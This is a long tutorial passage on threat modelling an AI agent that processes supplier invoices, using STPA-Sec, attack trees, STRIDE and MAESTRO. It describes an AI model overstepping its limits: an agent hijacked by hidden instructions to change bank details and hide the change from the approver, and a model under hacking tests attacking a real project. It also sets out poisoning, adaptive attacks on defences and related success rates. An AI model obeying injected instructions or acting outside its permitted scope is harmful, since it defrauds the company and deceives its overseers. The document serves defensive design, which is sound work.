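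This step differs greatly when the controller is a learned model. In ordinary software, an analyst can find the controller's picture in named variables, such as one that records whether an aircraft has landed. A language model has no labelled variable for "this supplier has moved banks". *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, adds that AI controllers take in raw data instead of structured fields and represent knowledge in statistical models instead of explicit logic.

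An attacker can therefore alter the agent's picture of the world in several ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts. Marks on a scanned invoice can make the agent misread an amount, but only on that invoice. A false document in the store can mislead the agent whenever a search returns it, until someone deletes it. Poisoned training data affects every company that uses the model until the vendor retrains or replaces it. The analyst should draw all three sources, including the vendor's training process.

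The diagram can also make the system look safer than it is. It shows the company sending instructions to the agent and suppliers sending only information, but a supplier may be able to command the agent in practice. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that software usually adds each tool's output to the text the model is working from, where it can influence everything the model does next. One remedy is to mark every arrow whose content reaches the model as text and treat it as a possible source of commands.

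An analyst can do all this without knowing how the model reaches its decisions. Parada (2023) gives this as the reason for applying STPA-Sec to machine learning in an MIT thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*. Models may have millions or billions of parameters, which makes their outputs hard to explain, so Parada looks at the relationships between the parts of the system around the model. The thesis focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and offers general recommendations for such systems. General advice is of limited use with this method, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the particular system.

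Supervised learning adds another control relationship to the diagram. Suppose the company trained a fraud detector on past invoices, using the approver's decisions as the right answers. Each approval would then release a payment and also help train the detector to recognise genuine invoices. The approver would control both the payment and the detector's training, but would probably be thinking only about the payment.

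### Sixteen cases to consider

In the third step, the analyst works out when each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The invoice company has four commands, which makes 16 cases. Each cell below describes the circumstances that would make the action unsafe.

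| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes bank details | The supplier has moved banks (H-1) | The supplier has not moved banks (H-1) | The change comes after the payment has gone to the old account (H-1) | Does not apply |
| Agent queues payment | The invoice is genuine and due (H-3) | The company does not owe the money (H-1), or the payment reference contains another supplier's prices (H-2) | A genuine invoice is already overdue (H-3) | Does not apply |
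| Agent requests approval | A genuine payment is waiting in the queue (H-3) | The summary leaves out a change of account (H-1) | The agent has not yet compared the invoice with earlier ones (H-1) | Does not apply |
| Approver approves | The payment is genuine and due (H-3) | The account does not belong to the supplier (H-1) | A false change of account follows the approval but comes before the payment (H-1) | Does not apply |

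The last column is empty because it covers only commands that have a duration, such as applying a brake, and all four commands here happen at a single moment. That leaves 12 cases. If the approver could approve a supplier's invoices for a month at a time, the bottom right cell would need an entry.

The circumstances have to describe what is actually true. "The agent changes the bank details because it has misread the invoice" would be a mistake at this stage, since it gives a cause. Causes come later, and an analyst who writes one in too early may not look for the others.

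The mistimed approval is easy to overlook. The approver could check the account, find it correct and approve the payment. If the agent then changed the account before the payment tool looked it up, the money would go to the attacker, even though neither the approver nor the payment tool had made a mistake. One solution is for the payment tool to pay only the account that the approver saw.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe action as provably complete, but an analyst may still miss some of the circumstances within each kind. They also advise checking whether a command carries a quantity that could be too large or too small, such as the sum in a payment.

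Many of a learned controller's commands also carry free text, which is why the table includes the payment reference. The analyst must also keep cases that the agent's instructions forbid. The advice in STPA is to keep cases for which safeguards exist, because a safeguard may fail, and this is especially relevant to a model that follows its instructions most but not all of the time.

### Down to an injected instruction

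In the fourth step, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action and writes them up as loss scenarios. For example, the analyst looks for reasons why the agent would change a supplier's bank details when the supplier has not moved banks. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command, and for security they also ask how an adversary could cause each one.

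1. The controller has failed physically. This seems unlikely here, because a server that crashed would hardly write a plausible account number into the database.
2. The control algorithm is flawed. The company may have told the agent to update the records whenever an invoice shows a new account. An adversary could also have poisoned the vendor's training data so that the model treats a certain phrase as proof of authority.
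3. Another controller has sent an unsafe command. The diagram shows nobody outside the company with authority over the agent, so an analyst might move on. But text from mail intake reaches the model together with the company's instructions, and a sender can phrase it as an order. This is indirect prompt injection.
4. The controller's picture is wrong. A forged letter says that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent has no independent way to check.

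The analyst arrives at prompt injection by asking who could command the agent, without looking it up in a catalogue of attacks. But someone who didn't know that language models confuse data with instructions could work through the same list and miss the third cause, so the method does not replace knowledge of how AI systems fail.

Leveson and Thomas warn against stopping at a label such as "prompt injection", because causes listed in isolation do not show how they combine. A complete scenario might begin with a fraudster who knows that a supplier is about to bill the company and sends an email in the supplier's name. The attached document contains an instruction to the agent, in white text on a white background, to record a new account and not mention it. Mail intake extracts all the text, including the hidden instruction, and the agent changes the record. When the real invoice arrives, it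 passes every check and the company pays the fraudster.

The forged letter in the fourth cause would lead to the same payment. A filter that detects hidden instructions might stop the white text, but it would have nothing to detect in the letter, which contains only a false statement. A defence that covers both has to come later on the path, at the change of account or at the payment.

The analyst must also consider safe commands that go wrong on their way to the thing they control. The agent might leave the bank details alone while an intruder edits the database directly, or someone might alter a payment between the approver's decision and the bank. Neither scenario involves the model, so a team that set out to secure only the model would not look for them.

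The fourth step has less structure than the third, and newcomers can get stuck on it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find the gaps. *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (Sidhu, 2018) adds structure with attack trees, making each unsafe command the attacker's goal.

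### Up to a design requirement

Negating the unsafe action gives a constraint on the controller, which is that the agent must not change a supplier's bank details unless the supplier has moved banks. Engineers could program a similar constraint into a brake controller, but writing this one into the agent's instructions would only make compliance more likely. The agent also has no reliable information about who owns the account, so the company needs to enforce the constraint outside the agent.

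Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to check each tool call before it takes effect. They divide the rules for such software into four types: sequences of actions to block, sequences to require, sequences to allow without asking anyone, and sequences that need a person's confirmation. The invoice company could block payments to unconfirmed accounts, require a notice to the finance team after every change, allow payments to accounts it has already confirmed to go straight to the approver, and ask a person to confirm each new account. The design requirement is then the phone check suggested earlier, with one addition:

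*The payment tool must not pay an account that the agent has added or changed until someone in finance has confirmed it with the supplier, using contact details that the agent cannot edit.*

The last clause is easy to leave out. Phoning a supplier on a number already on file is unsafe if the number is stored in the supplier database, which the agent can change. An attacker could have the agent replace the phone number first and the bank account a month later. The analyst finds this attack by treating the finance team as a new controller and asking where the team gets its information about the supplier.

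The new confirmation step also needs its own row in the table of unsafe actions. If finance takes too long to confirm a genuine change, the supplier goes unpaid (H-3). An attacker who can no longer redirect money could still hold up payments to a competitor by sending false notices. The company could keep paying the last confirmed account during the check, but that would be wrong if the supplier had closed that account. A deadline for the phone call seems better, though finance would need enough staff to meet it.

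Each result refers back to the one before, so the company can trace the requirement to an unsafe change of bank details, then to H-1, and then to L-1 and L-3. If a manager later proposes dropping the phone call to save time, the company can check the record to see which losses the call was meant to prevent.

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on an invented calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. They described the agent in Alloy, a language for formal models, and used its analyser to search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private information reached an outsider by email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This guarantee covers only the formal model. A real system would also need accurate labels for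 private data and software that enforces the rules correctly, which Doshi and colleagues had not yet built.

### Leaks that no command explains

Only one of the invoice company's 12 cases, the one with the payment reference, involves disclosure. If someone copied supplier data as it travelled from mail intake to the agent, every command would still be correct and on time, so an analyst following the third step would have no reason to consider the copying.

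*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) treats this as a general weakness of the method. Yu et al. argue that STPA-Sec examines what a command does but not the channel that carries it, and that it leaves out anything with no role in the control loop. In a vehicle software update, for example, the method leads an analyst to ask whether the vehicle might accept an illegal request, but not whether someone is eavesdropping. Yu et al. also find that the method's prompts, which come from safety work, do little to help analysts recognise information-security problems.

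Their adaptation, STPA-DFSec, keeps the four steps but changes what the analyst examines. In the first step, the analyst uses confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts. In the second, the analyst maps data flows instead of the control structure. The map consists of functions, such as encrypting or transmitting data, that each take in data, process it and pass it on. For each function, the analyst asks what would go wrong if it did not run, if it ran, or if it took too long. The causes may lie in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the available computing power, or the links between functions.

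Yu et al. tried both methods on a digital car key, which lets a driver lock and unlock the doors from a smartphone. They used the original method to examine commands, such as registering the phone with the server, and the new method to examine functions, such as encrypting the phone's data. The phone might skip the encryption but report success, use a forged key, run an algorithm that an attacker has altered, or take so long that the whole operation fails.

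The original method did find a leak, in a case where the phone registers successfully but the account name and password are exposed. Eavesdropping is among the causes. Yu et al. had already listed the disclosure of sensitive information as a weakness to look for, which suggests that STPA-Sec can deal with confidentiality if the analyst includes it in the first step. The method seems to lack guidance on leaks more than the ability to represent them.

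The data-flow results gave more technical detail. A single STPA-Sec scenario, in which an attacker modifies the phone's software, corresponded to the skipped encryption, the forged key and the altered algorithm. One data-flow scenario could also correspond to several STPA-Sec scenarios, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption function. Yu et al. conclude that the methods complement each other. The data-flow version suits the engineers who design the data processing, while STPA-Sec suits those who decide what the system should do. Yu et al. did both analyses themselves on what they call a toy example, so the comparison is better evidence that the results differ in kind than that either method finds more. Neither method ranks its scenarios, and Yu et al. suggest borrowing a scoring system to rank them.

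For the invoice assistant, the search for earlier invoices is a useful function to examine. If it doesn't run, the agent may accept an inflated price because it has no earlier prices for comparison. If it runs too broadly, it can put one supplier's prices into the text the agent uses to process another supplier's invoice, where an injected instruction could make the agent leak them. A suitable requirement is that the search return documents only from the supplier whose invoice the agent is processing. That would also prevent the leak through the payment reference, unless an attacker could make the agent process an invoice under a competitor's name.

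The map also leads the analyst to ask where the model runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the text of every invoice leaves the company before the agent issues any command. The company may accept that, but it should at least ask what the vendor keeps and who can read it.

### Harm with no outside attacker

The first three steps don't depend on anyone intending to harm the company. A payment to the wrong account is a loss whether a fraudster planned it or the agent misread a digit. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so correcting a flaw may prevent both. Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes a single definition to cover safety and security, under which security has to include more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

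Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that shows how this can happen. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals why the meeting is being moved. The agent has done what the user asked, and nobody has attacked it. An analyst who had listed "private information reaches colleagues" as a loss would have had a reason to examine what the agent writes in its emails.

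A measure that prevents accidents may still fail against an attacker. A filter that looks for medical words could have caught the calendar agent's mistake, but an attacker could have the agent describe the appointment in other words. The confirmed-account rule in the invoice assistant is stronger because it does not depend on how the false account got into the database.

The model itself can also be the source of the harm. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills with internet access, and the model attacks a real software project instead of the practice target. A threat model that listed only outsiders who might attack the test would omit this case, but the hazard "the model acts on systems outside the test" covers it whatever the cause.

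Carlucci and colleagues define one of their losses similarly, as the loss of human control over a developer's internal infrastructure or code. They point out that this can develop gradually, without any dramatic failure. Before using STPA, they applied a related method for early designs to look for gaps in the controls that AI developers describe publicly. Those descriptions named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary developer pieced together from public documents, so real companies may have given someone this power without saying so.

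The invoice assistant has the same gap. The approver can refuse one payment at a time, but nobody has a command that stops the agent from editing the supplier database. The analyst cannot find this gap in the table of 16 cases, because the table contains only existing commands. The analyst has to return to the control structure and ask who would need to act if the agent began changing accounts at random one evening, and how they would find out.

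## How do attack trees and data-flow diagrams break the system down?

Security teams used attack trees and data-flow diagrams to break systems down before STPA-Sec existed. An attack tree divides an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it, while a data-flow diagram divides the system into parts and shows what passes between them. The invoice company could use either to look for ways the fraudulent payment could happen, and an attack tree would also let it estimate how likely that payment is.

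### From the attacker's goal to single actions

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a diagram and the ways of achieving it on the branches below. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. Schneier's example is opening a safe. The root is an OR node because the attacker could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or tamper with the installation. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker has to listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

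A small tree for the invoice assistant looks like this in outline:

- Money reaches the attacker's account (OR)
  - The attacker redirects a payment through the agent (AND)
    - An injected email makes the agent record the attacker's account as the supplier's
    - The approver approves the payment
  - The attacker redirects a payment through a stolen staff account

A fuller tree would add the forged letter, the bug in the mail server and the poisoned model. Schneier suggests building a tree by listing every attack on the goal, then every way of carrying out each attack, and so on down. Someone else should then add what the first analyst missed, and this process can go on for months. Schneier admits that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack.

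The analyst has to decide when to stop dividing an attack into smaller steps. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) treats the leaves, the lowest nodes of the tree, as indivisible actions by the attacker, which can each have a cost, a duration and a probability. But an analyst could still divide a leaf such as "send an injected email" into finding a supplier's name, writing the instruction and hiding it. It seems reasonable to stop once somebody can estimate these values for the leaf and splitting it further would not change the design.

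An analyst can also stop where another team's tree begins. Schneier drew an attack tree whose goal was to read a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program, and then placed that tree inside a larger one for reading a message sent between two computers. Anyone using the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree. This approach would suit the invoice company, which cannot inspect the vendor's model, although a figure from the vendor's tests may not hold for the invoice assistant.

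The PGP tree also shows why it helps to start from the goal. It included attacks much easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the victim types, while people worried about the length of PGP's keys. A team that spends months making the agent resist hidden instructions could similarly overlook the forged letter.

### Calculating up the tree

Once the leaves have values, the analyst works up to the root. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". If the values are costs, an AND node adds up its branches, because the attacker pays for every step, and an OR node takes the cheapest. For the probabilities of independent steps, the formulas are:

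- AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula works because the attacker fails only if every branch fails. It assumes that the attacker tries all of them. If the attacker will choose just one, the analyst should take the largest probability instead.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one injected email gets the attacker's account into the supplier database 2% of the time. If the attacker sends 50, the chance that they all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one works is about 64%. When the real supplier's next invoice arrives, the approver has one chance to notice the new account and misses it 10% of the time. This path therefore succeeds about 6% of the time (0.64 × 0.10). The path through a stolen staff account succeeds 3% of the time from start to finish. The chance that at least one of the two paths succeeds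 is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97), or about 9%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends measuring attacks this way because an attacker needs only one success. It says near-certain success takes roughly 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt works. This underestimates the number needed. If p is 2%, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 150.

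The result also depends on how the tree arranges the actions. All 50 emails aim to change the same record, so the approver checks once, after the emails. In a different system, the same actions might lead to 50 payments, one per email, with the approver checking each payment separately. Each email would then succeed 0.2% of the time, and the path would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.998⁵⁰).

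Costs don't have this problem. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) cites a proof by Mauw and Oostdijk that equivalent trees give the same value if the operations at the AND and OR nodes form a semiring. One requirement of a semiring is that the analyst can multiply out the brackets. With costs, adding £100 to the cheaper of two routes gives the same total as adding £100 to both and then taking the cheaper one. The two probability formulas don't meet this requirement, so an analyst who rearranges a tree to tidy it can change the calculated probability.

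*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* also introduces a node for steps that must happen in order. Order affects how long an attack takes, because the times of ordered steps add up, while parallel steps take only as long as the slowest one. For the invoice assistant, order also affects whether the attack works, because a false change of account achieves nothing after the payment.

Steps shared between branches cause another difficulty. Suppose the attacker buys access to a supplier's mailbox and uses it both to send the injected email and to answer the company's questions. A calculation that works up each branch separately counts the price of that access twice. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) proves that the upward calculation is correct for a true tree, in which no two branches share a step. With shared steps, finding the smallest attack is NP-hard,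 so no known method is fast for every large diagram. The invoice company's tree is small enough to try every combination.

### What a countermeasure buys

An attack tree can show how much a countermeasure is worth. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

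The phone check from the previous section has the same limit. Suppose the injection route costs the attacker £1,000 and a stolen staff login costs £4,000. Having to deceive the finance team on the phone might raise the cost of the injection route to £20,000, but the attacker could still reach the goal for £4,000 by using the stolen login. The check covers only accounts that the agent has added or changed, so if a thief logs in as a member of the finance team and changes the account without the agent, the payment tool won't wait for a phone call. The company should extend the check to every change of account and have a different member of staff confirm each one, so that the thief can't record a false confirmation with the same stolen login.

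Schneier adds that the analyst has to know who the attackers are. Bored students are unlikely to bribe anyone, whereas organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. The invoice company might ignore the risk that someone poisons the vendor's training data if it expects only small-time fraudsters.

### When one step changes the odds of another

The 9% total depends on the approver missing 10% of bad payments. Suppose the company measured that 10% by giving approvers accurate summaries of invoices, some of which listed false accounts. In the attack, the attacker controls the agent that writes the approver's summary and can make it leave out the change of account. If the approver then misses 80% of bad payments, the path succeeds about 51% of the time (0.64 × 0.80), and the total rises from 9% to 52%.

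Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and both give the injection the same chance of working. The general formula for an AND node multiplies the probability of one step by the probability of the next *given that the first has succeeded*. An analyst may use the ordinary probability of the next step only if the first step has no effect on it. Here the agent writes what the approver reads, so success at the first step makes success at the second more likely. The 80% figure is invented but plausible, since an even larger share of the testers in the Claude Code experiment let a dangerous command through.

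The 50 emails may not be independent either. If they are identical and the model always responds the same way, the chance stays at 2%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 64%. But someone at the company might notice a run of strange emails and block the sender.

Experiments suggest that repetition helps attackers, though less than the formula predicts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded that testing repeated attempts to hijack an agent may give more realistic results than testing single ones. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Two independent attempts, each with a 57% chance, would already give an 82% chance of at least one success. The average probably combines attacks that nearly always work with others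 that hardly ever do, and repeating the second kind achieves little.

Designers can make steps independent of each other. Suppose the finance team phones the supplier to check the account and misses a false one 5% of the time. The attacker can influence the summary but not the phone call, so the company can more confidently multiply the injection path's 51% by 5%, which gives about 2.5%. The total falls to about 5.5%, most of it from the stolen staff account. If the agent could edit the phone number, the two steps would depend on each other again and the 5% estimate would be unreliable.

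### How much to trust a low number

The 2% at the injection leaf looks like a figure a company could take from a published test, but such figures vary greatly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites benchmarks in which indirect prompt injection succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers test a defence. The original tests of the 12 defences mentioned earlier had often relied on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke all 12 with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries an attack, sees how well it does and improves it to beat that particular defence. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time, and in one case the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. More than 500 people also competed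 to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

These attackers had a lot of computing power and in some cases could see how confident a detector was that it had found an attack. A fraudster who emails the invoice company gets no such feedback, but may be able to buy access to the same vendor's model and practise in private. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. So the same leaf could reasonably be given a probability of 2% for an amateur using an old trick and a far higher one for a patient professional.

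NIST reports that over 400 participants in a competition made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against each. So none of these models is immune, but we can infer little about how often attacks succeed. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a success rate of one in 5,000 would produce at least one success against a given model 98% of the time.

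Burnap warns that good data on risk are often lacking, so people still need to use their judgement. A sensible precaution is to check whether a decision would change if an estimate were much worse. Even if every injection worked and the approver missed every bad payment, the phone check would limit the injection path to 5% and the total to about 8%. The decision to add the check therefore depends on the 5% rather than the 2%, so the company would do better to test its phone calls than to refine its estimate of the model.

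### Opening one box at a time

A data-flow diagram starts from the system instead of the attacker. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) explains that the diagram's processes can be any running code, and its outside parties can be people or code beyond the designers' control. Security analysts later added trust boundaries to these diagrams.

The analyst usually begins by drawing the whole system as a single box. For the invoice company, this box is the assistant, surrounded by the suppliers, staff, bank and vendor. At this stage the diagram shows only one boundary, between the company and the outside world.

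Expanding the original box produces a second diagram, with mail intake, the agent and the payment tool as processes, and the document store and supplier database as data stores. Every flow into or out of the original box must reappear in this diagram, which helps the analyst notice anything missing. The boundary between the document store and the agent first appears at this level.

A third diagram breaks the agent down into searching, reading, updating records, queuing payments and writing summaries. In this diagram, the company's instructions and the supplier's text enter the same process. A common rule is to keep breaking a process down as long as a trust boundary runs through it. Analysts can't follow this rule for a language model, because trusted and untrusted text mix inside it and they can't divide it into smaller processes.

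After finishing the diagram, the analyst checks it against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form the name. Shostack writes in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999.

| Threat | Meaning | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster emails in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder edits an old invoice in the document store |
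| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee denies changing an account, and the log does not show who did it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | A payment reference contains a competitor's prices |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of long invoices delay the genuine ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A supplier gets the agent to change bank details |

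Checking six threats for every element takes a long time, so analysts use two shortcuts. In STRIDE-per-element, they consider only the threats that apply to each kind of element. For example, an attacker can read, alter or block a data flow, so they check for those threats but not for impersonation. In STRIDE-per-interaction, they consider a flow together with the elements at both ends. This is closer to how an attack develops, but they still examine one connection at a time, and the theft that began with a false notice in March and ended with a payment in June used several.

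*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes applying STRIDE to a test system that measures the state of a power grid. The method was lightweight and worked well for components, but it could miss threats that arise only from interactions between them.

### What to add to the diagram for AI

An ordinary data-flow diagram of the invoice assistant leaves out several things that an attacker could use.

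- Training data: the analyst should draw the vendor's data as a store and the training as a process, even though both are outside the company. Who can add to the data, and how would the company find out that the model had changed?
- Retrieved text that acts as an instruction: as in the control structure, the analyst should mark the arrow from the document store to the agent as a possible command.
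- Memory: if the agent keeps notes between invoices, the notes need a data store with arrows in both directions. Who can cause something to enter the notes, and how long does it stay there?
- Tool permissions: an arrow from the agent to the supplier database does not show whether the agent can read one record or rewrite them all. The analyst should write the permission on the arrow, along with the login that the agent uses.

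Agents don't fit the diagram's element types well. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* observes that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that one process may trust the agent while another should treat it as a potentially malicious outsider. An analyst who draws the agent only as a process will consider how someone might impersonate or overload it, but may not ask what it could do as an untrusted user of the supplier database.

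*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three threat-modelling methods designed for AI on a real system similar to the invoice assistant. That system uses language models to process customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. Its data-flow diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers compared each method's results with the security organisation OWASP's list of ten threats to language-model applications.

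The method based on STRIDE found data poisoning, disclosure and denial of service, but missed prompt injection, even though the system reads email from outsiders. The other two methods found prompt injection in all four processes that the researchers analysed. One organises the search by attacks on datasets, models and inputs, and the other is a software tool that draws on catalogues such as ATLAS. None of the three found threats from the supply chain or from excessive agency, which means giving a model more power or independence than is safe.

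Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied one system and examined only the processes that use AI and the flows around them. This narrow scope makes it harder to notice that a model's output goes somewhere dangerous, which may partly explain the missing threats. It is harder to explain the absence of prompt injection this way. Prompt injection fits within the six STRIDE categories, as the last row of the table above shows, but an analyst has to know about the attack to put it there.

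*ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a platform that adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE's six categories and uses AI models to analyse images of data-flow diagrams. This could save a great deal of time on a diagram with 27 flows. But a platform that works from the diagram will miss anything left out of it, so somebody still has to know that the agent keeps notes and include them in the diagram.

### Sorting the system into layers

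MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), instead divides any system with AI agents into seven layers. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes the layers and lists typical threats to each. The third column below applies them to the invoice assistant.

| Layer | Contents | In the invoice assistant | A threat on Huang's list |
|---|---|---|---|
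| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | The vendor's language model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Stored and retrieved data | Document store, supplier database | Someone alters data that the agent relies on |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | The code that connects the model to its tools | A library contains malicious code |
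| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that run the agents | Servers | An attacker moves from one server to another |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs and accuracy tests | False monitoring data hide an attack |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers | Access rules, any AI fraud detector | An attacker poisons the detector's data |
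| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and users that agents deal with | Suppliers, approver, payment tool | An attacker gets the agent to misuse a tool |

The analyst sorts the system into layers, lists the threats to each, and then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, a flaw in the infrastructure (layer 4) lets an attacker add false data to the agent's data store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on the false data, which damages the model (layer 1). The remaining steps are to assess the risks, plan countermeasures, put them in place, and monitor the results.

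That is a genuine attack path, but the layers do not explain how Huang found it. The instructions for this step are to analyse how the layers interact and consider how a weakness in one could affect others. Seven layers have 42 ordered pairs and 210 ordered triples, and the framework does not specify which to examine first. An attack tree narrows the search because its root is the loss, so the analyst can ignore any combination that doesn't lead there.

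OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's list of threats to systems in which several agents work together. *Case Studies*, part of an online playbook based on the guide, summarises its examples, which use MAESTRO. One example is an agent that reimburses employees' expenses. In its most dangerous pattern, the model invents a rule, the search returns a document that appears to support the rule, and the agent approves the claim. The invoice assistant could fail in the same way if the model invented a rule that regular suppliers may change banks without a check, and the search then returned an old, approved change from the document store.

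This path can occur without an attacker. *Case Studies* concludes that analysing layers one at a time misses the most dangerous chains. However, its examples are plausible scenarios, not incidents, and nobody compared the results with those of another method on the same system. The examples show that MAESTRO can describe such a path, but not that it leads analysts to find one.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists ten kinds of threat that the guide does not cover and seven that it covers only in part. Many arise between agents that are each working as intended. For instance, an attacker could split a forbidden task into parts that different agents each consider acceptable. An agent that checks another's work may also accept a wrong answer because the other agent sounds confident. The invoice company would face that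 problem if it replaced the human approver with a second agent. Even with a more complete list, an analyst still has to work out where these threats could occur in a particular system.

The layers are a matter of convention. In June 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), a version open for peer review, increased the number of layers from seven to ten, so the same invoice fraud may cross a different number of them under the new version. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the ten layers as falling into three groups, covering infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; agency, environment and execution; and governance and accountability.

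So the layers mainly sort threats, and they help to find paths when the analyst combines them with something that has a direction, such as an attack tree. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) calls the framework a conceptual map. The analyst can take a node of the attack tree and ask how an attacker could reach it from each layer. For the node "the supplier database contains the attacker's account", an intruder on the database server (layer 4) or a malicious library in the agent's software (layer 3) could insert the account. False logs (layer 5) could keep anyone from noticing the change before the payment. The small tree at the start of this section had none of these branches.

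### Why CyBOK calls attack trees component-driven

Burnap counts STRIDE as component-driven, which makes sense because the analyst goes through the elements of a diagram. The same label seems odd for attack trees, which start from a goal and work down.

How much of a system an attack tree covers depends on the goal at its top. Schneier's tree starts from "Open the safe", which for a bank would be only one part of a much larger problem. The tree also starts from what an attacker wants, whereas system-driven analysis starts from what the system is for. If the agent forgets an invoice and a supplier goes unpaid, the tree leaves out that loss because no attacker caused it.

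Teams can use attack trees top-down or bottom-up. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, explains that a team can use them to find threats, to organise threats found by other means, or both. A team works top-down when it starts from a loss to the whole company and uses that loss to decide which parts to examine. If it instead fills in the tree from a list of weaknesses in each component, it is working bottom-up, even if it draws the root first.

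The tree for the invoice assistant had a system-level goal from the start, but the first estimate of 9% relied on component-level evidence because the company had measured the approver's performance separately from the agent. The analyst had to ask what the approver would see once the attacker controlled the agent to reach 52%.

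## What does an analysis that starts from the components do differently?

An analyst who starts from the invoice assistant's components might examine the document store first and never write down that the company must not pay a criminal. Early component-first work produced long lists of risks. The 2025 method from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel goes further by letting the analyst trace how an attacker could get from one component to the next.

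### A list of 78 risks

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs. It identifies 78 risks to these components, picks out a top ten, and treats system-wide risks separately. To use it, an engineer matches the parts of a real system to the nine components and considers the risks listed for each.

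Such a list can include effects that involve several components. Under raw data, for example, McGraw and colleagues warn about models whose output later becomes their input. They repeat a rumour that Google's translation system once learned from web pages it had translated itself. Anyone applying that entry to the invoice assistant would have reason to ask what happens to approved invoices.

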